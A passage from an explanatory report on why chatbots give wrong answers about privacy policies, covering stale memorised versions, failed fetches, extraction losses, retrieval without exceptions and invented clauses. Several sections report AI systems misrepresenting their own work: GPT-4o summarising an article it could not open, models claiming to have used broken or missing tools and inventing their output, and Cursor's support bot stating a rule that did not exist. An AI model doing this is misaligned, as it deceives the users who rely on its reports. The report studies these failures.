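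Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Recall differed much more, with the model able to recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the rarely viewed ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones, but it helped far less with facts the model had not stored.

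This suggests that a current model may have stored more of a moderately well-known company's policy than its answers show, and that a reasoning mode could help it recall some of the rest. Two features of the test limit how far the result applies to privacy policies. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a small shop's policy, which may appear in the training data once or not at all. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls facts that occur exactly once "monofacts" and places them at the far end of the range over which recall declines. Calderon and colleagues also chose only facts that do not change over time, which excludes most of what a privacy policy contains.

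The GDPR is close to an ideal text for a model to recall from training. It has one official text, which many sites reprint, and lawyers, regulators and universities explain it in many different ways. Companies also cite it in their own policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite Articles 45 and 46 on transfers abroad, and Mistral cites Articles 32 and 46. A single company's policy is reprinted and discussed far less, which is one likely reason the chatbots in GenAIPABench scored higher on regulations than on company policies.

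When a model has only a weak memory of an obscure company, it may substitute what it learned about a better-known one. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a way to improve answers about rare facts, notes that models tend to confuse such facts with more popular ones. A model asked about the guitar-string shop might therefore describe a large retailer's policy. The answer could still be true, because companies borrow clauses from one another. A clause about user feedback in xAI's policy of October 2024 closely matches one in Anthropic's policy of March 2023, down to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. A model that had learned only Anthropic's clause could describe xAI's almost perfectly.

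### Accurate memories of old policies

The xAI example comes from *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, in which Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how AI companies revise their own policies. They began with 11 companies in five countries but left out the general policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI. For the other nine, they recovered 74 policy versions from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The earliest took effect in February 2021 and the latest in July 2025.

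The table shows the six companies with the most versions. The last column follows from the dates and counts that Tao and colleagues give.

| Company | Versions | Period | Average months between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | February 2021 to June 2025 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 13 | February 2023 to May 2025 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | 12 | September 2023 to May 2025 | 1.8 |
| xAI | 9 | November 2023 to July 2025 | 2.5 |
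| DeepSeek | 7 | November 2023 to July 2025 | 3.3 |
| Cohere | 5 | April 2021 to September 2024 | 10.3 |

These intervals are rough because the archive may have missed some versions and OpenAI's count may include its separate European policy, in which case each document changed less often. Still, a model whose training data ended a year before the user's question could easily be four or five versions behind on OpenAI's policy.

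The researchers used software to compare each version with the previous one, sentence by sentence. It ignored identical sentences, marked a sentence as modified if the other version had a similar one, and counted the rest as added or deleted. It found 3,463 edits, an average of more than 50 per revision, and most were additions. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by topic. The largest group concerned the data that the company itself collects, and provisions for particular countries or groups of people also changed often.

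After some of the edits, a model that correctly remembered the old policy would give a badly wrong answer. Until December 2023, Mistral's policy stated that the company "does not collect private or customer data". The next version described the data the company collected. xAI at first treated everyone under 18 as a child and later lowered the limit to 13. Other edits are so small that a model remembering only the gist would miss them. OpenAI removed the word "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which turned a possibility into a commitment, and later put it back.

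What a model learned from an old policy can become correct again. In September 2022, OpenAI's privacy policy listed "other users" among those who might receive personal information. OpenAI dropped them from the next version and later restored them with specific examples.

AI companies' policies probably change faster than most, because these companies launch products frequently and Tao and colleagues found that their policy changes often coincided with launches. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) covers the wider web with a dataset of about a million policies. According to Tao and colleagues, it found that policies doubled in length and that the GDPR had a large effect on how they changed. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which follows website policies from 1996 to 2021, also attributes changes to new privacy laws. A new law can therefore make what a model learned about many companies'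 policies outdated within a few months. Among the AI companies, by contrast, most events affected only one company's policy.

Users' locations cause a similar problem, because several current documents can share a name. OpenAI has one policy for Europe and another for most other users, and someone who asks about "OpenAI's privacy policy" hasn't specified which. Companies also move material out of the main document. In February 2025, xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into an addendum, and Mistral moved its list of outside service providers to a separate site. A model trained on the older versions might describe the right practice but point the user to a section that no longer exists.

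### A retention clause that changes after the cutoff

Suppose a large video service, famous enough that models learned its policy in training, changes how long it keeps viewing history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | The policy states: "We delete your viewing history after 12 months." |
| 30 June 2025 | A developer stops collecting training data for a new model. |
| 1 February 2026 | The video service changes the period to 24 months. |
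| 15 April 2026 | The developer releases the model. |
| 10 October 2026 | A user asks the model how long the service keeps viewing history. |

Without a web search, the model answers "12 months". It has recalled the clause perfectly, and the answer has been wrong for more than eight months. The user might well trust it, because the model came out after the policy changed. A bigger model or more time to reason would not help, since both improve access to what the training data contained, and the 24-month clause was never there. Extra press coverage of the old clause would only make the wrong answer more likely. (Researchers can use dated changes like this one to test whether an answer came from memory.)

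A model may also miss changes made shortly before its cutoff date. If the service had made the change on 1 May 2025, the training data could have included both clauses, but with years of snapshots and articles for the old one and only two months of them for the new one. If frequency affects recall of policies as it does recall of scholarly references, the model might still answer "12 months".

If the service made the change only in its American policy and kept 12 months in its European one, the same answer would be correct for a user in Berlin and wrong for one in Boston.

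## Fetching the policy from the web

In the last example, a model that opened the video service's website could have read the 24-month clause and given the right answer. But before the model writes an answer and cites its source, the software has to decide to search, choose a page, load it, extract the text and pick out the relevant passages. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the model with the wrong text or none, and the user usually sees only the finished answer.

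### Deciding to search

A chatbot that can search may still answer without searching. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT has browsing enabled by default, but this only means that the model can search when current information seems useful. A question about how long a company keeps data doesn't seem to need current information, so the model could easily answer from memory. OpenAI also wrote that many requests through the API, which other companies' software uses, come without browsing tools, so a customer service bot built on the same model may be unable to search.

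### Choosing a page

When a chatbot fetches the wrong page, it is often a near-duplicate of the right privacy policy, such as an old version or one for another country. Some sites choose the version by the visitor's location, and the chatbot's software may be running in a different country from the user. A search can also return a news article or a summary of the policy, and either may leave out the clause the user needs.

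Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of how well chatbots find a particular web page. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. The researchers gave every excerpt to eight chatbots with web search, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots still got more than 60% of the queries wrong overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

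Those products are now nearly two years old, and finding a named company's policy is probably easier than identifying an article from an excerpt. The chatbots' tendency to cite copies carries over better to privacy policies. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article although *USA Today* blocks its crawler. Unlike a republished news story, which is usually much the same as the original, a copy of a privacy policy may be several versions old because whoever copied it has little reason to update it.

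### Loading the page

When a program requests a web page, the server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success, 404 for a missing page or 403 for a refusal. A 200 doesn't guarantee that the page's main content has arrived. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a program that downloads a page but doesn't run its scripts, then used a language model to label what came back. About 60% of the requests returned a 200, and in 20.9% of those cases all or most of the main content was missing.

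The table shows the results for ordinary websites, grouped by popularity, and for pages cited in ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers from 2023. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Pages | Refused | Returned a 200 | 200s without the main content | Main content obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most popular sites | 17.1% | 69.4% | 26.3% | 51% |
| Sites ranked 10,001 to 100,000 | 18.6% | 66.1% | 20.9% | 52% |
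| Sites ranked 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 14.7% | 71.1% | 16.4% | 59% |
| Pages cited in ExpertQA | 25.7% | 52.1% | 23.2% | 40% |

The labels probably mark slightly too many responses as unusable. After a second model reviewed a sample from one part of the data, the estimated share of unusable HTTP 200 responses in that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

On the ranked sites, the most common problem was text loaded by scripts. The program received the menu and the footer but little or nothing in between. Opening these pages in browser software that runs scripts recovered the main content 75% of the time. But the median page took 19.7 seconds in the browser software, compared with 1.6 seconds in the simple program, so developers have a reason to try the simple program first.

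Other responses contained a bot check, a cookie notice or the site's homepage instead of the requested page. Zhang also requested a nonexistent page from each site, and 13.1% of the sites that responded returned status code 200, which means the request succeeded. A chatbot that guesses the address of the guitar-string shop's policy might therefore get the shop's homepage with a success code.

Zhang found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, often failed to notice when a page had no text worth reading. When asked to classify the responses, it caught 11 of 12 bot checks but only about a third of 48 pages whose main text had not loaded. A crude rule that flagged any response with too little text caught 88% of them. The rule should suit privacy policies particularly well because they are long, so a two-sentence "policy" is almost certainly a failed download.

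### What happens after a failed fetch

In May 2024, Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. ChatGPT could browse the web by then, but The Verge's robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to stay away from, barred ChatGPT's browser from the whole site. The model, GPT-4o, produced an entirely invented summary anyway. Willison writes in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that it should have replied that it couldn't open the page. Willison calls the case a new form of an old problem, in which chatbots guessed a page's contents from its address.

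It is unclear whether the model received an error message or nothing at all. Either way, it had the article's address and a request written as if the article existed. News sites often put the headline in the address, which is enough to suggest what an article might contain. The address of a privacy policy often contains the company's name, a country code and the words "privacy policy", and a model needs little more to write a believable policy. An error message is short, and it leads to an honest answer only if training has taught the model to give it enough weight against the request and the address.

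OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning version on tasks with disabled or malfunctioning tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. It then tested models with a broken browsing tool, counting an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or thought. The older o3 model gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. In a similar test where every browsing request returned an error, GPT-5.1 was deceptive 9.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 9.1%, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

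In 2025, these models became much less likely to make things up after a failed fetch, but they still sometimes did. The tests closely resemble the training, and they use failures that produce an obvious error. When a page returns a 200 status code but only a menu, the model sees no error. That situation may be harder, and OpenAI did not publish a rate for it.

The format of the request could matter too. On questions with a missing image, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt set strict output requirements, such as giving only a whole number, and 54% of the time when it didn't. GPT-5.1 attempted one about 34% of the time in both cases. GPT-5.2 was much worse than GPT-5.1 at handling missing images, though about equally good at handling broken browsing. Despite the browsing result, GPT-5.2 might not admit a failed fetch if a user asked, "How many days? Just the number."

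Anthropic has tested a related situation, in which a request needs a tool the model doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview avoided making things up 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Earlier models often claimed to have used the tool and made up its output. A user who saw that output would have had good reason to think the software had fetched something.

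The companies ran these tests on their own models, whereas the Tow Center tested finished products from the outside. It expected chatbots to decline when a publisher had blocked their crawlers. ChatGPT never declined in 200 queries. It misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered, although none of the publishers had blocked it, so declining often evidently doesn't show that a chatbot can tell which pages it has failed to read.

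### Text lost in extraction

Once a page or file has loaded, a program called an extractor turns it into plain text for the model. Extractors can drop text that a person would see. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) measured this for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files by hiding a unique string in each place where text can appear and checking which strings reached the extractor's output. Li tested ten widely used extractors and found 12 places where at least one dropped visible text. Eight of these places were in Word files, and two of the six Word extractors missed six of those eight places, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

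Such text is common. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, 56% had a footer, 24% a header and 13% a footnote.

To test how models answer when extraction drops part of a document, Li wrote an equipment manual whose footer gave a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. An extractor removed the footer, and Li asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 for the maximum pressure. All three replied, in effect, "Not stated" in all ten trials. When the limit was in the main text, they gave it every time. The models had read the extracted text correctly, but a user who could see the footer would have found their answer plainly wrong.

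Li also uploaded the manual to four chat products in October 2026 and asked for a summary. Gemini left out the limit in all ten trials and Claude in six. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot included it or noted the problem every time. Li also tested four coding agents, which choose their own tools for opening files. Three missed the limit in every trial, and the fourth, Claude Code, never did. Li attributes such differences mainly to how a product reads the file, so switching to a stronger model may not help.

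Li's figures do not apply to most privacy policies, which are web pages. They matter more to a company that collects its suppliers' policies as Word files. If one of those files has "Applies to customers in the EU only" in its footer, the model may describe the policy as if it covered everyone.

Zhang compared simple downloads of web pages with browser versions of the same pages. When both had the main content, the simple download kept a median of 98.5% of the sentences and numbers, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth of them. In a privacy policy, the missing text could include the table of retention periods.

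### Passages without their exceptions

Chatbot software may give the model the whole policy or only part of it. To select a part, it typically picks the passages that best match the question, much as PriBot did. This shortens the model's input, but it works badly for legal documents, where an exception may be pages away from the rule.

Suppose section 4 of the guitar-string shop's policy reads "We delete order records after 24 months," and section 9 reads "If you dispute a charge, we keep the related paperwork for six years." The question "How long do you keep my orders?" resembles section 4 much more closely, so a customer in the middle of a dispute would get the answer "24 months", with a correct quotation and a working link, even though the shop keeps the paperwork for that dispute for six years. Checking the quotation wouldn't reveal the error, so someone would have to read section 9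 to find it.

When the passages don't contain the answer, the model may invent one, as GPT-4o did with the Verge article, or wrongly state that the policy doesn't address the question. Li's experiment produced the second error in every trial. For someone who wants to know whether a company shares health data, "the policy doesn't mention it" could be just as misleading as a made-up clause, even though it looks more cautious.

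Zhang's further analysis suggests how often incomplete pages could cause such mistakes. ExpertQA links claims to the web pages that supported them in 2023. Zhang fetched the pages again and had a language model judge whether they still supported the claims. When every HTTP 200 response counted as the real page, 21.9% of the previously supported claims seemed to have lost their support. After Zhang set aside the responses without usable content, the figure was 5.8%. Most of the apparent losses therefore came from bot checks, substitute pages and missing text. Software that monitors policies this way could report that a company has deleted its retention clause when the software has only failed to load the page.

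Zhang recommends that fetching tools label what they return, for example as a bot check or an error page, instead of passing on the text as if it were the requested page. The model would then have a basis for answering "I couldn't open the policy" rather than "The policy doesn't say."

### Answering and citing

A model that has the right text can still misstate it or cite a source that doesn't support its answer. The most detailed figures come from the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study it ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

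Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing problems. It had them in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the rate would be about 18%.

The problems included missing links, links to pages that did not exist and links to real pages that lacked the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of the references "ceremonial citations" because they made the research look thorough but did not support the text. Similarly, a model could invent a retention period and link to the company's real privacy policy. A citation can also lead to the wrong section of the right policy. Many users would take the link as proof and not open it.

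Direct quotations were also sometimes wrong, with significant inaccuracies in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included them. In one, Perplexity changed a statement that the EU's membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" into one that they "remain unmet". Such a change is hard to spot because both versions sound like something the European Parliament might write. A similar change to a quotation from a privacy policy could make something a company might do read as something it promises to do.

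The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later, as they adopted web search. Access to search seems to make chatbots more likely to answer, whether or not they find anything useful. They were also sometimes wrong when they reported a gap. For example, Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that the broadcaster had published nothing on a topic it had covered. Similarly, "I couldn't find a privacy policy for this shop" is weak evidence that the shop has none.

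The broadcasters have an interest in how chatbots use their work, and they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged some of the false attributions. The assistants have also changed since the study. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 2025 results, so there may not have been a newer round by then.

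News is also harder than most questions about privacy policies. Not counting sourcing problems, the assistants had significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. "How long does Spotify keep search queries?" is much more like the World Cup question, if the chatbot has opened the current policy for the user's country.

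## Inventing clauses that sound right

A chatbot that has neither fetched a company's privacy policy nor learned it in training can still invent a convincing clause for it. The user's question shows the model what kind of document to imitate, and the training data contain many privacy policies.

Suppose a user asks, "According to its privacy policy, how long does Twang Strings keep my data?" Twang Strings, the guitar-string shop, really deletes order records after 24 months. The model has never seen its policy, but it answers:

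> Twang Strings retains your personal information only for as long as necessary to fulfil your orders and comply with its legal obligations. It keeps order records for seven years, then securely deletes them.

The table shows where the words probably come from. It is a reconstruction, since a model doesn't record its sources.

| Words in the answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| "Twang Strings" | The prompt |
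| "retains your personal information" | The prompt's "keep my data", in the usual wording of policies |
| "only for as long as necessary" | The genre |
| "to fulfil your orders" | The genre, plus a guess from the name that this is a shop |
| "and comply with its legal obligations" | The genre |
| "It keeps order records for" | The genre, plus the same guess |
| "seven years" | The genre calls for a period here, but neither it nor the prompt determines which one |
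| "after which it securely deletes them" | The genre |

Some words in this answer are much easier to predict than others. After "only for as long as", almost any policy continues with "necessary" or something close to it. After "It keeps order records for", dozens of periods are plausible. The model picks one, and on another attempt it might pick two years or six. Both phrases come out in the same confident legal prose, so the reader can't tell that the first ending was nearly certain and the second was close to random.

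A company's name can shape the clause in less obvious ways. If the shop were Twang Saiten GmbH, "GmbH" would mark it as a German or Austrian company, and the model would probably be more likely to mention a right to complain to a data protection authority. That would be a sensible guess, since Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li (2025), in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, found that 87% of the policies of large EU companies mentioned this right, compared with 60% for large American ones.

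### Why so many policies share their wording

The law explains why policies cover the same topics. They also use the same sentences, partly because many businesses don't write their own. Some use a policy generator, an online tool that assembles a policy from ready-made text. Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2025), in *Overcoming Language Barriers*, found that 18% of the local Swiss websites they analysed openly used one. The most popular generators were free or cost about $100 a year, and the researchers suspect that small firms are the main users.

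Other businesses may use a policy generator without saying so. *Is It a Trap?* (2023) compared the policies of 46,472 Android apps with the output of ten generators and found that 18.1% were similar enough to count as a match. A search for telltale phrases found only 6.6%, so the estimate depends a lot on the method.

If Twang Strings created its privacy policy with a popular generator, a model may have been trained on nearly all of the same text from other companies' websites. Attributing that text to Twang Strings would still be a guess, because the prompt doesn't show whether the shop used a generator, or which one.

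Large companies with lawyers also produce very similar text. In *Analyzing Corporate Privacy Policies using AI Chatbots*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that 73% of about 2,500 American listed companies made a general statement about protecting data, while only 40% mentioned any specific measure, such as encryption or limits on staff access. *Decoding the Legalese* quotes a typical general statement, in which one company promises "commercially reasonable safeguards" and then warns that no transmission over the internet is completely secure.

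### Summaries of pages that never existed

Willison (2023) gives an early demonstration of this kind of invention in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*. In March 2023, ChatGPT could not open web pages, although many users thought it could. Willison made up four addresses on the news site Ars Technica and asked ChatGPT to summarise each article.

The first two web addresses suggested that Taylor Swift was secretly a panda and that she had discovered a new breed of panda. ChatGPT refused to summarise either because, it said, the stories were fictional. The third was about Swift arguing for science education and was dated March 2023. ChatGPT refused again because it took that date to be in the future. The fourth was the same except that the year was 2021, and ChatGPT summarised the article, including a tweet by Swift for a science teachers' conference and thanks to teachers for their work.

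ChatGPT couldn't open any of the four pages, but it refused three of the requests because the articles seemed implausible, not because it lacked access. A user who saw the first two refusals could easily have concluded that ChatGPT was checking the site, and Willison admits he briefly wondered whether it was. ChatGPT invented an article from the few words in the fourth address. When Willison gave the same address to GPT-4, then a new model, it invented a different one, an opinion piece that Swift had supposedly written for Ars Technica.

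The test is outdated, since ChatGPT has long been able to browse the web. It was also a demonstration with a handful of addresses, so it can't show how often such inventions occurred.

Privacy policies may be easy to invent because their web addresses are almost always plausible, whereas an implausible address gave ChatGPT a reason to refuse. Huang and colleagues' software tried adding "/privacy-policy" and "/privacy" to the web addresses of 2,892 companies. The first led to an existing page for 54.5% of them and the second for 48.6%. If a user made up such an address for Twang Strings, nothing in it would show that it was invented.

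### Why invented clauses are often true

Xie and colleagues also measured how common particular clauses are. They went through ten privacy laws, one from the EU and nine from American states, and identified 34 kinds of clause that these laws call for. They then had a language model look for each kind in the English-language policies of 4,896 popular websites and large companies. The model made some mistakes but did well on policies that people had labelled by hand.

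In this sample, 91% of sites listed the kinds of personal data they share, sell or disclose. *Decoding the Legalese* reports that 95.4% of 10,000 websites had some text about sharing. If 90% of policies disclosed sharing with third parties, a program that always answered "yes" when asked about it would be right for 90 out of 100 companies, without seeing their policies or knowing their names.

The table gives the better guess for several questions, using Xie and colleagues' figures.

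| Question about the policy | Better guess | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give the purposes of collecting data? | Yes | 98% |
| Does it list the kinds of data that the company shares, sells or discloses? | Yes | 91% |
| Does it give contact details for privacy questions? | Yes | 90% |
| Does it mention a right to have data deleted? | Yes | 80% |
| Does it explain how to appeal against the company's decision on a request? | No | 78% |
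| Does it give a retention period or the criteria for setting one? | Yes | 74% |
| Does it mention a right to receive data in a portable format? | Yes | 55% |

Across all 34 clauses, a program that always says "yes" would be right about 55% of the time. A program that knew how common each clause was, and always chose the likelier answer, would be right about 79% of the time. A language model has read enough policies to have a rough sense of what they usually contain, so 79% is a more useful benchmark than a coin toss for judging whether a chatbot knows anything about a particular company. (The image studies described earlier ran into a similar problem, with models scoring well on pictures they had never received.)

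A model's score depends heavily on the mix of questions in the test. Xie and colleagues found that most policies cover what a company collects and shares, but they cover how users can exercise their rights less consistently. If a test consists mainly of questions about collection and sharing, a model can score high using only general knowledge of privacy policies.

These rates don't apply equally to every company. In the sample, 85% of the 1,000 most popular sites gave a retention period or criteria, but only 68% of those ranked between 10,001 and 100,000 did. Twang Strings would rank far lower, so "yes" is probably a worse guess for it than for Spotify.

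A small change in the question can also change the base rate a lot. Huang and colleagues report that only 26% of companies explicitly mention that they might share data with third parties. This is compatible with the 91% because the 26% comes from the passages about why companies collect data, and it counts only the companies that gave sharing as a purpose. Someone who overlooked that restriction would guess "no" and usually be wrong.

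### Periods and names are harder to guess

Guessing works much less well when the user asks for a detail. Huang and colleagues found that 61% of companies said they kept data for a limited time without saying how long. Only 9.9% stated a period, and these ranged from one day to 50 years, with a median of two years. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) examined 91 online shops' policies and found specific periods in only eight.

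If a model answers that a company's policy sets a period of two years, the answer is right only if the policy states a period, as roughly one in ten do, and that period is two years. Even if a quarter of the companies that state a period had chosen two years, the answer would be right for only about 2.5% of all companies. The same reasoning applies to "seven years" and "30 days".

The vague answer, "only as long as necessary", is much more likely to be right, but it can still be wrong or badly incomplete. *Decoding the Legalese* quotes retention passages from two companies. The first company's policy opens with almost exactly that phrase, then sets limits of up to five years for data connected with its services to clients and up to three years for other data. The company also indefinitely keeps some details of people who opt out of marketing, so that it knows not to contact them. A model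 that guessed the stock phrase would have been right, but it would have omitted the time limits and the opt-out exception, which a customer might want to know.

The second company gives no retention period. It says only that some personal information may remain in its database after a deletion request, for reasons such as keeping its historical record intact. The stock phrase would have implied a limit that isn't in the policy.

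The answers that are easiest to guess are often the least useful. A user who asks how long a company keeps data usually wants a number, and a model that guesses one is much more likely to be wrong than a model that answers in general terms.

Models can also invent contact details. A model that answers that a policy explains how to contact the company would be right for 90% of the sites in Xie and colleagues' sample, but a user who wants to send a deletion request needs the actual address. The model can guess an email address by combining "privacy@" with the company's web domain, and will presumably sometimes be right. It has no comparable way to work out the name of the person responsible or the street address of the office. If the address is wrong, the request may reach no one, and the user may think the company is ignoring it.

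The names of the companies that receive the data are also hard to guess, in this case because policies often don't give them. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* found that policies left most third parties unnamed. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), a study of mobile apps, often found nothing more specific than "we may share your information". Suppose a model answers that Twang Strings' policy lists Stripe as its payment processor. The shop may use Stripe, as many small shops do, while its policy mentions only "payment providers". The answer would then be wrong about the policy, but a user who saw Stripe on the shop's checkout page would wrongly think that the model had read the policy.

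### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

There is good evidence that different chatbots don't make their mistakes independently, so putting the same question to several of them and trusting the answer if they agree is not a reliable check.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models from four developers write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion. For each question, the model wrote four options and marked one as correct. The researchers then shuffled the options and gave the question to every model in a fresh conversation. One question asks which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". This interaction doesn't exist, so the "correct" answer is just the one marked by the model that wrote the question.

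Other models matched the first model's choice 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a second version, the first model wrote a paragraph about its imaginary concept before writing the question. The answering models never saw the paragraph, yet they matched the first model's choice 86% of the time.

Some of this came from clues in the options. In the second version, for most models, the marked answer was the longest of the four in more than half of the questions. The researchers answered 340 of the questions themselves and scored about 35% on the first kind and 55% on the second, so people can use the clues too. But the models did far better, and none of the simple strategies the researchers tested, such as choosing the longest option, could explain their results.

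Memorizing the same text doesn't explain these results either, since Google searches for more than 90% of the invented concepts returned nothing relevant. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is overlap in the training data, which leads the models to extend what they have learned in similar ways. Older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored close to chance, while newer models with 7 or 8 billion did well even before chat training. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, and they describe the cause as an open question.

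The models sometimes identified the material as invented. They recognised imaginary paragraphs more often when the researchers asked directly whether the concept was real than when "this concept does not exist" was one of the answer options. A chatbot might similarly say it has no information about Twang Strings if asked directly, but still describe its retention clause if the user assumes there is one.

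A rough calculation shows how much shared habits weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose that two chatbots are equally likely to both have the policy or both lack it, and that they agree 95% of the time when they have it. If they guess independently among four answers when they lack it, they agree 25% of the time, and seeing them agree raises the probability that they have the policy from 50% to 79%. If shared habits make them agree 86% of the time without it, the probability rises only to 52%.

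The 86% is only an illustration here, because it comes from multiple-choice questions that models wrote, and a real user's question about a policy contains fewer clues. The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier. But models have even more shared material to draw on for privacy policies than for imaginary physics. If three chatbots say that Twang Strings keeps data "only as long as necessary", they may have learned the same stock phrase. Agreement on an odd detail, such as 27 months, would be more informative, though all three could have picked it up from the same outdated page.

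### Two companies' own bots

People have more reason to trust a chatbot about a company's rules when the company runs the chatbot. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, noticed that it was logging them out when they switched computers. One of them contacted customer support, and an AI bot called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", although Cursor had no such rule.

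The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where other users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that the company took three hours to correct the mistake there. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

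The bot's rule resembles the invented clause about Twang Strings. The customer's message described the logouts, and many software subscriptions limit the number of devices, so a device limit was a natural explanation. Neither Fisher nor Goldman reports whether the bot could look up Cursor's terms. If it could, the error may have begun with a failed search or a misreading.

The other well-known case is older and less clear. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction. The airline refused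 it, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the matter as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

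Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or have to check one against the other.

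Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but didn't supply them. The tribunal held that it was not enough "to assert that a contract says something without actually providing the contract". Someone who relies on a chatbot's account of a missing privacy policy is in much the same position. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

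The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot's answer was an AI hallucination, though many accounts of the case treat it as one. According to the decision, Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and chatbots in general are described only as automated systems that respond to a user's input. The law firm McMillan also says in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt's conversation took place on 11 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer named a specific refund form. The answer may well have been a scripted reply that somebody at the airline had written badly or failed to update.

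The case therefore helps show who has to pay for a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence that language models invent policies. Cursor's case is much better evidence, since the company itself blamed an AI bot and said the rule didn't exist.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* uses both cases to make a broader claim, that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Its examples don't support a claim that broad, since the only ruling it describes is the one from British Columbia, and Cursor's dispute took place on Reddit. The article does show that others are taking the risk seriously. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, listed hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 report, and since May 2025 Lloyd's of London has offered insurance against claims from customers harmed by a faulty AI product.

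Someone who gets a wrong answer about a privacy policy would probably find it harder to win such a case than Moffatt did. Moffatt could calculate the loss by comparing two fares. If Twang Strings' own chatbot promised to delete order records after 30 days and the shop kept them for 24 months, most customers would struggle to show they had lost money.

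## The GenAIPABench experiment with and without the policy text

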